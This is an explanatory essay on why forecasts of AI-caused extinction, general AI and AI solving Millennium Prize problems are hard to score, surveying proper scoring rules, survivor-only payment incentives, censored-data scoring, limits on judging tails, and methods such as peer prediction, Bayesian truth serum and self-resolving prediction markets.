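# Scoring and combining forecasts of sudden, transformative AI outcomes

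## The forecasts in question and why they are hard to score

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 100% that a person or computer program assigns to a future event. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) collect these forecasts for events with enormous consequences, including human extinction, and hope to use them to compare risks and decide what to do first. To do that, they need ways to tell good forecasts from bad ones and to combine forecasts from people who disagree. They can judge forecasts of elections or exchange rates by waiting for the outcome and comparing it with what each forecaster said, but they can't do this for many of the AI questions.

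In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 specialists and practised forecasters spent several months on threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the AI questions with the institute, the gravest one required participants to state the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Another question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the answer depended on one person's word, as participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

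The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as from 60 experienced forecasters. LEAP's organisers asked how likely AI is to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP studies, works through the question.

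These questions all concern a discontinuous outcome, meaning one that either happens or does not and that would break sharply with existing trends. General AI might arrive gradually, but its arrival is scored as a single event because the questions have a deadline and a yes-or-no answer.

A question resolves when it is settled as yes, no or a value, under criteria its author fixed in advance. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions. A single outcome reveals very little, since a 10% event that occurs may be the one in ten. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into points. Pooling means combining several forecasts into one. A superforecaster is a person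 with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range and geopolitical questions.

### How ordinary tournaments work

The usual model for a forecasting tournament is the ACE programme, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2010. Organisers pose questions about short-run events that anyone can verify, such as whether a certain head of government will still hold office on a certain date. Participants give probabilities and revise them as news comes in. When the date passes, the organisers resolve the question and publish scores. Public platforms do much the same all year round. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes how Metaculus scores its users, tracks their performance and merges their predictions into a consensus. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of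 Existential Risk*, call rapid accuracy feedback a prerequisite for learning. It also shows organisers early on whose judgement deserves more weight, which is how Philip Tetlock and collaborators could pick out the most accurate two percent of ACE forecasters, the original superforecasters.

### Five obstacles

**The answer comes too late.** Metaculus ran an AI forecasting tournament with prize money and told participants in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that some questions, usually those looking more than two years ahead, would resolve only after the organisers had judged the tournament and paid out. The prizes therefore could not depend on the answers to those questions.

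Long delays also make it harder for forecasters to learn. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, and Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that questions many years into the future allow very few rounds of this. Someone who gives a probability for 2100 will probably never get to check it. Karger and colleagues also expect people who must wait ten or twenty years for results to feel less accountable for being right. They cite earlier work by Tetlock in which delayed feedback was associated with stronger, more theory-driven forecasts, especially among "hedgehogs", people who explain most things by one big idea.

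Organisers can shorten the wait by asking about nearer events, but Karger and colleagues point out that the relevance of such questions to the distant risk is doubtful, while the questions that clearly matter may resolve decades after the decision they should have informed. Skill at short-range forecasting also may not carry over to long-range questions. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasters and could not tell whether people who forecast well over short spans also do so over long ones. Sempere doubts it because "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for questions about next month but may be a bad one for questions about the next fifty years. A forecaster who picked up the habit from hundreds of short questions may not realise where it came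 from or that they need to unlearn it.

**The outcome may leave nobody to score it.** Suppose two people forecast the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, one at 1% and the other at 30%. If humanity survives, the 1% forecast gets the better score. If humanity dies out, the 30% forecast was closer, but nobody is left to score it. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has a reason to answer near zero, whatever he or she believes. With the extinction threshold set at 5,000 people, there could be survivors, but they would be unlikely to score the forecasts.

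Sempere describes a milder version in which nobody dies. A forecaster who wants the prize should answer no when asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because the prize would be worth much less in a world that rich. Similarly, if a high forecast leads people to reduce the risk and this prevents the disaster, the forecast looks alarmist. Organisers could instead ask for the probability of disaster if nobody acts to reduce the risk, but that question can't be resolved once somebody does.

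Measuring calibration requires comparing forecast probabilities with how often the events happen, and human extinction can happen only once. Even the tournament's milder category, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, may have no precedent in recorded history, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades.

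Forecasts of rare but repeatable events do build up a track record, but it can mislead for a long time. Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. Until one occurs, which takes fifty years on average, people who say roughly 0% every year have a better track record than people who say 2%, although 2% is correct. The wait can easily outlast a tournament, because the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 0.98^20, or about two in three.

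A single precedent does not help much either. When LEAP's organisers put their question, mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years since the Clay Institute drew up its list. That might suggest a rate of one solution every 25 years, but Mayland rejects this figure because the problems are far older than the prize. He estimates that they are about a hundred years old on average, so one solution among seven problems looks like very slow progress. Both calculations rest on the same event, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The solution was also the work of humans, so the frequency of AI solutions at that time was zero.

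**People may dispute the definition even after the event.** Sempere reports that a colleague, Misha Yagudin, knows of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise enough for a forecasting question. The Bostrom question does not require choosing one, but participants have to forecast a philosopher's standards and willingness to make a public statement as well as the technology.

Metaculus took the opposite course and wrote a detailed test, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces for a market on Manifold, a prediction site where users trade on outcomes. A single unified system must be able to do all of the following:

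- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer dataset;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Even with this list, the result may depend on human judgement, because a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide it by majority vote if no demonstration or credible statement by a developer settles it first. A program could also match experts at every kind of desk work yet fail the test because it lacked skill with a model car. In a survey after the XPT, the organisers used another definition, under which AGI exists once cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or once AI transforms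 the world as profoundly as that would.

Forecasts about mathematics are also hard to score, even though a proof is either valid or not, because questions differ on what counts as a solution and how much of it must be the AI's work. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even a sound proof first published in 2026 therefore cannot count before 2028. For AI to have "substantially assisted" under LEAP's criteria, five specialists must agree that its part was original and important, and that the work probably could not have come about without it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed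 journal. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* does not require official recognition. A proof that a mathematician and an AI system wrote together could therefore count for LEAP but not for Metaculus. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 set off a controversy over credit, which Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* covers.

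**Past trends may be a poor guide to a break in trend.** In another of his LEAP forecasts, Mayland started from a trend to predict the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027. The organisers estimated that the share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland judged that it was doubling every year, and three doublings give about 2.2%. He then used his judgement to correct for things that might push the true figure above or below that, such as lax regulation or a serious accident.

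There is no such curve to extend for a Millennium Prize problem. AI scores on mathematics benchmarks were rising, but when his interviewer asked whether they were a useful comparison, Mayland said he did not know. Benchmark problems take far less sustained thought, and a task that looks hard to people may be easy for a machine with vast computing power, or the reverse.

Ordinary tournaments give little practice at predicting sudden breaks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that crude rules such as "predict no change" and "continue the current trend" do well on many questions because the quantity moves slowly, or because the event is improbable and does not occur. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would notice a break coming. Sempere argues that updating on evidence leads toward the truth only if the truth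 is among the possibilities the forecaster has in mind, and he suspects that with AI it often is not. He notes that most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" in which techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts see no special problem.

### Which obstacles affect which question

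The extinction question is the hardest to score. A headcount makes its outcome unusually clear, apart from possible argument over whether AI was the cause, but every other obstacle applies in full. For the general-AI question, the wait is tolerable and people will be around to check the answer, so the main difficulty is deciding what would count. The mathematics question is most like an ordinary tournament question. Forecasters and judges will still be around after it resolves, and careful wording can remove some of the ambiguity about credit, though it can't make up for the lack of earlier cases.

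| Obstacle | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | General AI by 2030 | AI and a Millennium Prize problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late answer | Severe: up to 78 years after the tournament | Moderate: eight years after the tournament | Moderate: deadlines up to 2040, and at least two years from publication to recognition |
| Nobody left to score | Severe | Slight: rewards might lose their value | None |
| No frequency | Severe: no precedent | Severe: no precedent | Strong: one earlier solution, by a human |
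| Disputed definition | Slight: only the cause is open to argument | Severe: many rival tests | Strong: credit and official recognition |
| Break in trend | Severe | Strong: benchmarks give partial guidance | Strong: benchmarks give partial guidance |

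## What scoring theory says about rare, distant and fatal outcomes

Forecasters who want a good score will report whatever number earns one, so organisers need a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting what they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by doing so, and under a strictly proper rule every other report has a worse expected score. The expected score is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. It can therefore take many questions for the benefit of honest reporting to appear in actual scores, and the guarantee fails if some outcomes leave the forecaster without a score.

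### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its best value is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

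Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability p and reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't influence the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. The expected log score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

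The slope of the expected log score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p and negative when q is above p. The expected score is therefore highest at q = p.

Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If organisers scored forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, someone who believed 2% would expect a score of 0.961 from saying 2% and 0.980 from saying zero. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reject this "linear score" for the same reason.

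Proper rules differ in how heavily they penalise a given mistake. Gneiting and Raftery present a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that explains the difference in terms of many decision-makers, each of whom takes a precaution if the probability of disaster is above their own threshold. A forecast of 0.1% when the true probability is 2% misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between those numbers. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it barely penalises this error. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

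As a result, the two rules can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. If the truth is 2%, the Brier score favours a forecast of 0.1% over one of 4.5%, because 0.1% is closer. The log score strongly favours 4.5%, which has an expected loss 0.009 above that of a 2% forecast, compared with 0.041 for 0.1%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so organisers have to choose the rule that suits their purpose.

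For existential risks, Karger and colleagues recommend log-based scoring because it is more sensitive at low probabilities. It also gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, and no later success can make up for that. But people's estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. Karger and colleagues note that people tend to give a remote danger too much weight when a question draws attention to it and to ignore it otherwise. A log score separates 0.1% sharply from 1%, so it will reflect some of this instability as well as real differences in judgement. Karger and colleagues propose that participants practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before the tournament.

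### How many questions a rare event takes

Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to each of a series of unrelated events, another gives 0.1%, and 2% is correct. The 0.1% forecaster scores better by 0.0004 Brier points whenever an event fails to happen, and worse by 0.0376 whenever one does happen. On average, the 0.1% forecaster scores worse by (0.02 − 0.001)², or 0.00036 points per question.

This gap is small compared with its standard deviation across questions, which is 0.0053. The average gap over n questions has a standard error of 0.0053/√n, so it takes about 870 questions for the expected gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. With the log score, the expected gap is 0.041 and its standard deviation is 0.42, so about 420 questions are enough. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

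| True probability | Rival forecast | Questions needed (Brier) | Questions needed (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 40 | 20 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 870 | 420 |
| 2% | 1% | 3,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 20,000 | 11,000 |

With fewer questions, the worse forecaster can easily score better. Over 100 questions in the 2% example, the 0.1% forecaster has the better Brier score about 40% of the time and the better log score about 13% of the time. The log score is more reliable here because it puts the 2% forecaster ahead after a single event, whereas the Brier score requires two.

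Large disagreements take far fewer questions to resolve. Twenty or forty would be enough to judge between forecasts of 1% and 30%, if there were that many questions like the one about human extinction. Forecasters can build records on other subjects, but someone has to decide which subjects are similar enough to extinction. According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, no reference class (a set of comparable past events) is ever clearly correct, and analysts choose one by intuition.

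The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Outcomes of questions about AI tend to move together because they share causes, such as the pace of progress and the amount of investment. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of even 0.01, no number of questions would be worth as much as 100 independent ones. Organisers who want to compare forecasters on rare events would therefore do better to spread their questions over unrelated subjects than to write more questions about AI.

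### When only survivors collect

A short calculation shows how strong the incentive to answer near zero on extinction questions is. Suppose that organisers pay each forecaster 1 minus the Brier score, but only if humanity survives. With probability p the forecaster gets nothing. With probability 1 − p humanity survives and the forecaster gets 1 − q². The expected payoff is

(1 − p)(1 − q²).

The forecaster's report does not affect the factor 1 − p, and 1 − q² is largest at q = 0, so the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes, unless they are certain of disaster. Someone who believes the risk is 30% expects a score of 0.637 from reporting 30% and 0.700 from reporting zero.

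Changing the scoring formula does not solve the problem. Gneiting and Raftery show that under any strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events, the reward when the event does not happen falls as the reported probability rises. If forecasters can collect only that reward, they always do best by reporting zero.

The result assumes that forecasters care only about the payment, or about a reputation that also depends on survival. At low probabilities, even a slight preference for honesty could outweigh the incentive to report zero. A forecaster who believes 2% gives up only 0.0004 of the prize by reporting it. The incentive is also weaker if people might still be able to pay after a disaster. If everyone agreed that the chance of this was 50%, organisers could restore the right incentive by promising double the payment after a disaster. If the chance is zero, no multiplier works, and organisers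 need another source of reward, such as bets paid in advance or scores that can be calculated without knowing the outcome.

### When only disasters count

The opposite mistake is to judge forecasters only after a disaster has happened, which makes always predicting disaster a good strategy. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, journalists sought out the economists who had predicted it and credited them with superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though a higher court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses both cases to introduce the problem, which it calls the forecaster's dilemma.

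Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. An "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, at 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking also reversed on these outcomes when they scored full probability distributions with the log score. When the predictable part was strong enough, the first forecaster scored better even on the extreme cases, so the dilemma mainly affects subjects that are hard to predict.

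The same thing happened with real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When Lerch and colleagues looked only at the most extreme tenth or so of quarters, the statistical model that did best overall fell behind a simpler one. On those quarters, all four models they tested even seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

The fatal case and the forecaster's dilemma have the same mathematical cause, which is that the weight of the score depends on the outcome. If organisers multiply a Brier or log score by a when the disaster happens and by b when it does not, the best report is

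q = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If a scoring scheme pays only survivors, the weight on disaster (a) is zero, and a forecaster does best by reporting 0%. If it judges forecasts only after a disaster, the weight on no disaster (b) is zero, and the best report is 100%. Forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe only when the two weights are equal.

For the same reason, forecasters will misreport their beliefs if organisers deliberately penalise complacency more than alarm, as some scholars favour for existential risks. If missing a disaster counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting 17%. Karger and colleagues argue that such rules would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They would keep the scoring neutral and let policymakers decide afterwards how much weight to give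 each kind of error.

To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case, including those where nothing unusual happened. Evaluators can also safely group forecasts by stated probability, as calibration checks do, but not by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast had predicted such high demand. Even a well-calibrated forecast will tend to look too low on days chosen because demand was high. A sudden AI breakthrough creates a similar temptation to judge forecasters on that event alone. Those who gave it a high probability will look prescient unless somebody also checks the breakthroughs they predicted that never came.

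### Forecasts of dates, including "never"

Many AI questions ask when something will happen. A full answer is a curve F(t), the probability that the event will have happened by time t. If the event might never happen, the curve levels off below 100%. For example, if a forecaster gives general AI a 30% chance of never arriving, their curve levels off at 70%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) reduces the whole curve to one number. At every date it takes the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by now?", and it adds these scores up over time:

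CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{T ≤ t})² dt.

Here T is the date of the event, and 1{T ≤ t} equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. If a forecaster names one year with complete confidence, the score is the number of years by which the forecast was wrong, so the penalty for a near miss is small. The log score does not reward near misses, because it depends only on the probability assigned to the date the event occurred.

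A forecast that gives some probability to "never" has an infinite CRPS. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" 30%, their curve has reached 70% by 2040, and general AI arrives that year. Every later year adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the score, so the total grows without limit. If general AI never arrives, every year eventually adds almost 0.49. Gneiting and Raftery show that the CRPS is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean, but a date that may be "never" has no finite mean.

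Organisers can fix this by ending the sum at a set date, such as 2100, and treating everything after it as "not by 2100". The score stays proper, but it no longer distinguishes someone who expects the event in 2110 from someone who expects it never to happen. That probably matters little for most decisions.

### Scoring before the event has happened

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know that those patients will die later, but not when. Statisticians call such data right-censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the forecast at the same point as the observations. If organisers score a forecast at the end of 2030, the possible results are each date up to then and "not yet". The forecaster's curve gives a probability for each of these, and a proper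 rule can score them. If the event has not happened by then, the log score is ln(1 − F(2030)), the log of the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet".

Waghmare and Ziegel report that statisticians used versions of the CRPS and the Brier score for unfinished data that others later found to be improper, but that the log version is proper. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proved that extensions of four standard rules are proper under certain conditions. Jonkers and colleagues explain that some of these extensions need weights based on the true distribution of event dates, which forecasters are trying to estimate. In their experiments, rules that took the weights from the forecast itself sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true one.

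Even a proper score can mislead before the event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2%. After a year without it, their log scores for that year are ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.98 = −0.020. The first forecaster falls behind the second by 0.085 in each such year, but gains 1.61 on the second in the year general AI arrives. The first forecaster therefore finishes ahead if it arrives within 19 years, and behind if it takes longer.

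As in Sempere's pandemic example, a forecaster who is right can score worse than others for years. If the true risk is 10% a year, there is still a 59% chance that the event doesn't happen in five years. The risk may also change over time. Someone who said 10% for every year may have been wrong about the past few years and right about the next one, if AI systems have improved enough. A poor score from years without the event is evidence against the early forecasts, but it counts against the later ones only if the same reasoning produced both.

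For the same reason, scores cannot test a forecast beyond the observed period. Two curves that agree up to 2030 get identical scores in 2030, even if one then rises to 90% by 2050 and the other stays flat. Jonkers and colleagues prove that their scores can identify the true curve only over the dates that the observations cover.

Their method also assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to the event. This holds if the closing date is fixed in advance, but not if a forecasting platform shuts down because AI has upended the economy. Extinction would itself end the observation, so "not yet" is the only result anyone could record, and the forecaster again does best by saying zero.

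Questions with distant deadlines can also distort track records. Suppose 100 unrelated developments each have a 30% chance of happening by 2050, and ten have happened by 2030. Those ten questions resolve as yes, but none of the others can resolve as no until 2050. On the resolved questions alone, a forecaster who said 90% to everything has a Brier score of 0.01, and one who correctly said 30% has 0.49. To avoid this, organisers can wait until 2050 to count any of the questions, or they can ask from the start for a probability by 2030 and score all 100 on that. The Brier formula that Jonkers and colleagues derive follows the same principle by giving early events no weight if observation is certain to end before the deadline.

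### What scores cannot detect in the tails

When a question is about the size of a disaster, such as how many people it will kill, the forecast is a probability distribution over death tolls. Its tail describes how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises. Organisers who care most about the worst cases can apply the CRPS only to tolls above a high threshold. This version is proper, and in simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the accurate forecaster again scored better than the extremist under it.

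It has a serious weakness when the sample contains no extreme events. If every observation falls below the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to values above it, and whoever gave the least scores best. Lerch and colleagues ran tests with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are relatively common. As they raised the threshold, the tests increasingly favoured the forecast that gave too little probability to extreme values. In general, they found little benefit in emphasising the tail rather than using an ordinary proper score. For disasters on a scale that nobody has yet seen, emphasising the tail would favour the forecasters who considered them least likely.

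Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more general limit. Suppose we blend an accurate forecast G with a heavier-tailed forecast F, giving F a small weight λ and G the remaining 1 − λ. However small λ is, F supplies most of the blend's probability at high enough death tolls, so the blend has a heavier tail than G. Yet its expected score differs from that of G by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, the expected loss from reporting G if F were true. When λ is one in a million, the expected scores are almost the same, even though the probabilities that G and the blend give to a disaster may differ by larger and larger factors as its death toll rises.

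Similar algebra bounds the loss from the more dangerous mistake of ignoring a heavy tail that exists. If the blend is the true distribution and a forecaster reports G, the expected loss is at most λ times that same number.

Organisers can't get around this by asking about the tail directly. Suppose they ask for the highest possible death toll. If a forecaster thinks the limit is one million, and then learns of a minute chance of one billion, the correct answer becomes one billion. Expected scores barely change, because they weight each outcome by its probability. Under any scoring formula, if the chance of one billion is small enough, "one million" still gets the better expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the same problem affects the standard measures of how heavy a tail is.

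The theorem makes two mild assumptions, that expected scores are finite and that forecasters may report blends of other forecasts. It concerns the shape of the tail as tolls grow without limit, so it does not rule out questions about a fixed threshold. Organisers can still ask for the probability that a disaster will kill more than 10% of humanity, and under the Brier and log scores forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as someone survives to apply the scores. Brehmer and Strokorb also see more promise in high quantiles, such as the death toll that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. These questions still need a great deal of data. If the true probability is 0.1%, it would take more than ten thousand independent cases to distinguish a forecaster who reports 0.1% from one who reports 0.01%.

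## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

When an outcome will come too late, or leave nobody to score it, organisers can score forecasts immediately by comparing them with other people's. Payment then no longer depends on survival, so forecasters lose their reason to answer zero on an extinction question. But their best answer now depends on what everyone else reports, so organisers can offer a weaker guarantee than with a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty whatever other people do. Under most of the methods below, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest.

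The simplest method rewards people for giving the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and illustrates the flaw in this one with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species should still answer "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know it. Rewarding agreement therefore discourages specialists from reporting what only they know, which is the reason for asking them.

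### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction. The organisers use each person's answer to work out how likely a peer is to give a particular answer. Once the peer has answered, they score the first person by applying a proper scoring rule to that probability.

Suppose organisers ask experts whether a new technology is dangerous. The experts all start with the same 10% probability of danger, called a common prior. Each then examines separate evidence, which looks alarming 80% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. An expert who sees alarming evidence should raise their probability of danger to 31% and put the chance that a colleague also sees alarming evidence at 38%. An expert who sees reassuring evidence should lower those probabilities to 3% and 22% respectively.

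If the organisers paid experts for matching a colleague's answer, an alarmed expert would do best to answer "reassuring", since there is a 62% chance that the colleague saw something reassuring. Under peer prediction, the organisers treat the answer "alarming" as a 38% forecast that the colleague will answer "alarming", and the answer "reassuring" as a 22% forecast of the same event. An alarmed expert believes the probability is 38%, so answering honestly gives an expected Brier score of 0.237, which is better than the 0.265 expected from answering "reassuring" because lower scores are better.

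This works only if the organisers know all the probabilities in the example and the experts agree on them. The experts' evidence must also be independent, given whether the technology is dangerous. These are demanding assumptions for a question about AI and extinction, where people disagree mainly about the starting probability, which the method assumes they share.

Even when the assumptions hold, experts can score better by all always answering "reassuring" than by being honest. Each then gets a Brier score of 0.047, while honest experts average 0.187. This is also an equilibrium, because no expert can gain by being the only one to change their answer. Later researchers designed versions that remove the advantage. One of them, correlated agreement, rewards two people for agreeing on the same question and penalises them if their answers to different questions also agree. Someone who gives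 the same answer to everything gains nothing, but the method needs many questions.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the organisers to know the common prior. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The organisers then calculate an information score for each answer k,

ln(x_k / y_k),

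where x_k is the share of people who chose it and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. An answer earns a positive score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

The method works because people with a common prior should treat their own evidence as a clue to what others have seen. In the example, alarmed experts expect 38% of the others to be alarmed, while reassured experts expect only 22%. Each expert should therefore think the group as a whole underestimates how common his or her view is. In a large group, an alarmed expert expects an information score of 0.13 for answering honestly and −0.31 for hiding the evidence.

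The respondents must still have a common prior, and there must be enough of them for the percentage choosing each answer to be meaningful. They must also choose from a fixed list of answers, so organisers who want a probability have to divide the scale into bands. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that used the method for long-range energy prices. For oil in Australia, predicting a rise of 11% to 25%, or of 51% or more, would have earned an expert a high positive score, but predicting 26% to 50% would have earned a negative one. A middle forecast can't sensibly be worse than the forecasts on both sides of it, and Lehmann takes the result as a sign that the method's assumptions failed.

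Few respondents could follow the formula, so most experimenters don't explain it. They just tell people that honest answers will earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This does change behaviour. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 81% of students chose to donate to a public good in a hypothetical vote, compared with 40% in a real one. When students were told before the hypothetical vote that honesty would pay, 66% chose to donate. This is evidence about the effect of the announcement rather than the formula, since the students could have responded the same way whatever the formula was. The announcement may also be false, because honesty earns the most only if others are honest too.

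Weaver and Prelec ran one experiment without such an announcement. Participants saw only their score after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. This is better evidence for the method itself, though recognising a name is much easier than forecasting.

### Surrogate scoring rules

Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen took a different approach. Their surrogate scoring rules keep an ordinary proper rule but replace the missing outcome with a noisy yes-or-no substitute built from other people's forecasts, and then correct for the noise. Let e₁ be the chance that the substitute is "no" when the event happens, and e₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the event does not. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the ordinary scores for a forecast q in the two cases, the surrogate score is

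[(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

when the substitute is "yes", and

[(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

when it is "no".

For example, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the substitute is wrong 20% of the time in both cases, the surrogate score is 1.08 for a "yes" and −0.26 for a "no". These scores average 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't, so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, although each individual score is noisier.

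The organisers have to estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree with one another across many questions. This works if forecasters make independent errors, are right more often than wrong, and are about equally reliable on every question. If they share a mistaken view, their agreement makes the substitute look more accurate than it is. For human extinction, the organisers would have to use error rates from other subjects. They would be assuming that people who are reliable about elections are equally reliable about extinction, which is a large part of what they wanted to find out.

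### Self-resolving prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, traders profit if they move the market's probability toward what eventually happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that pays traders for moving it toward its own final forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. If r is the final forecast, a forecaster who moves the probability from q₀ to q earns

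r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who moves the probability from 5% to 10% gains 0.036 if the market closes at 12%, and loses 0.017 if it closes back at 5%.

The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so they have the most information. A rational forecaster who believes 10% should expect a better-informed successor to forecast 10% on average, because if they expected a higher figure, they would already have reason to raise their own forecast. The formula above is a log score with r in place of the outcome, so the best report is again the forecaster's true belief.

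A forecaster might still exaggerate to mislead later forecasters and pull the final forecast in the same direction. The influence of one report fades as more people add their own evidence, so Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last few forecasters a flat fee. If everyone repeats the same number, the formula pays them all zero, because nobody has improved on the forecast before theirs.

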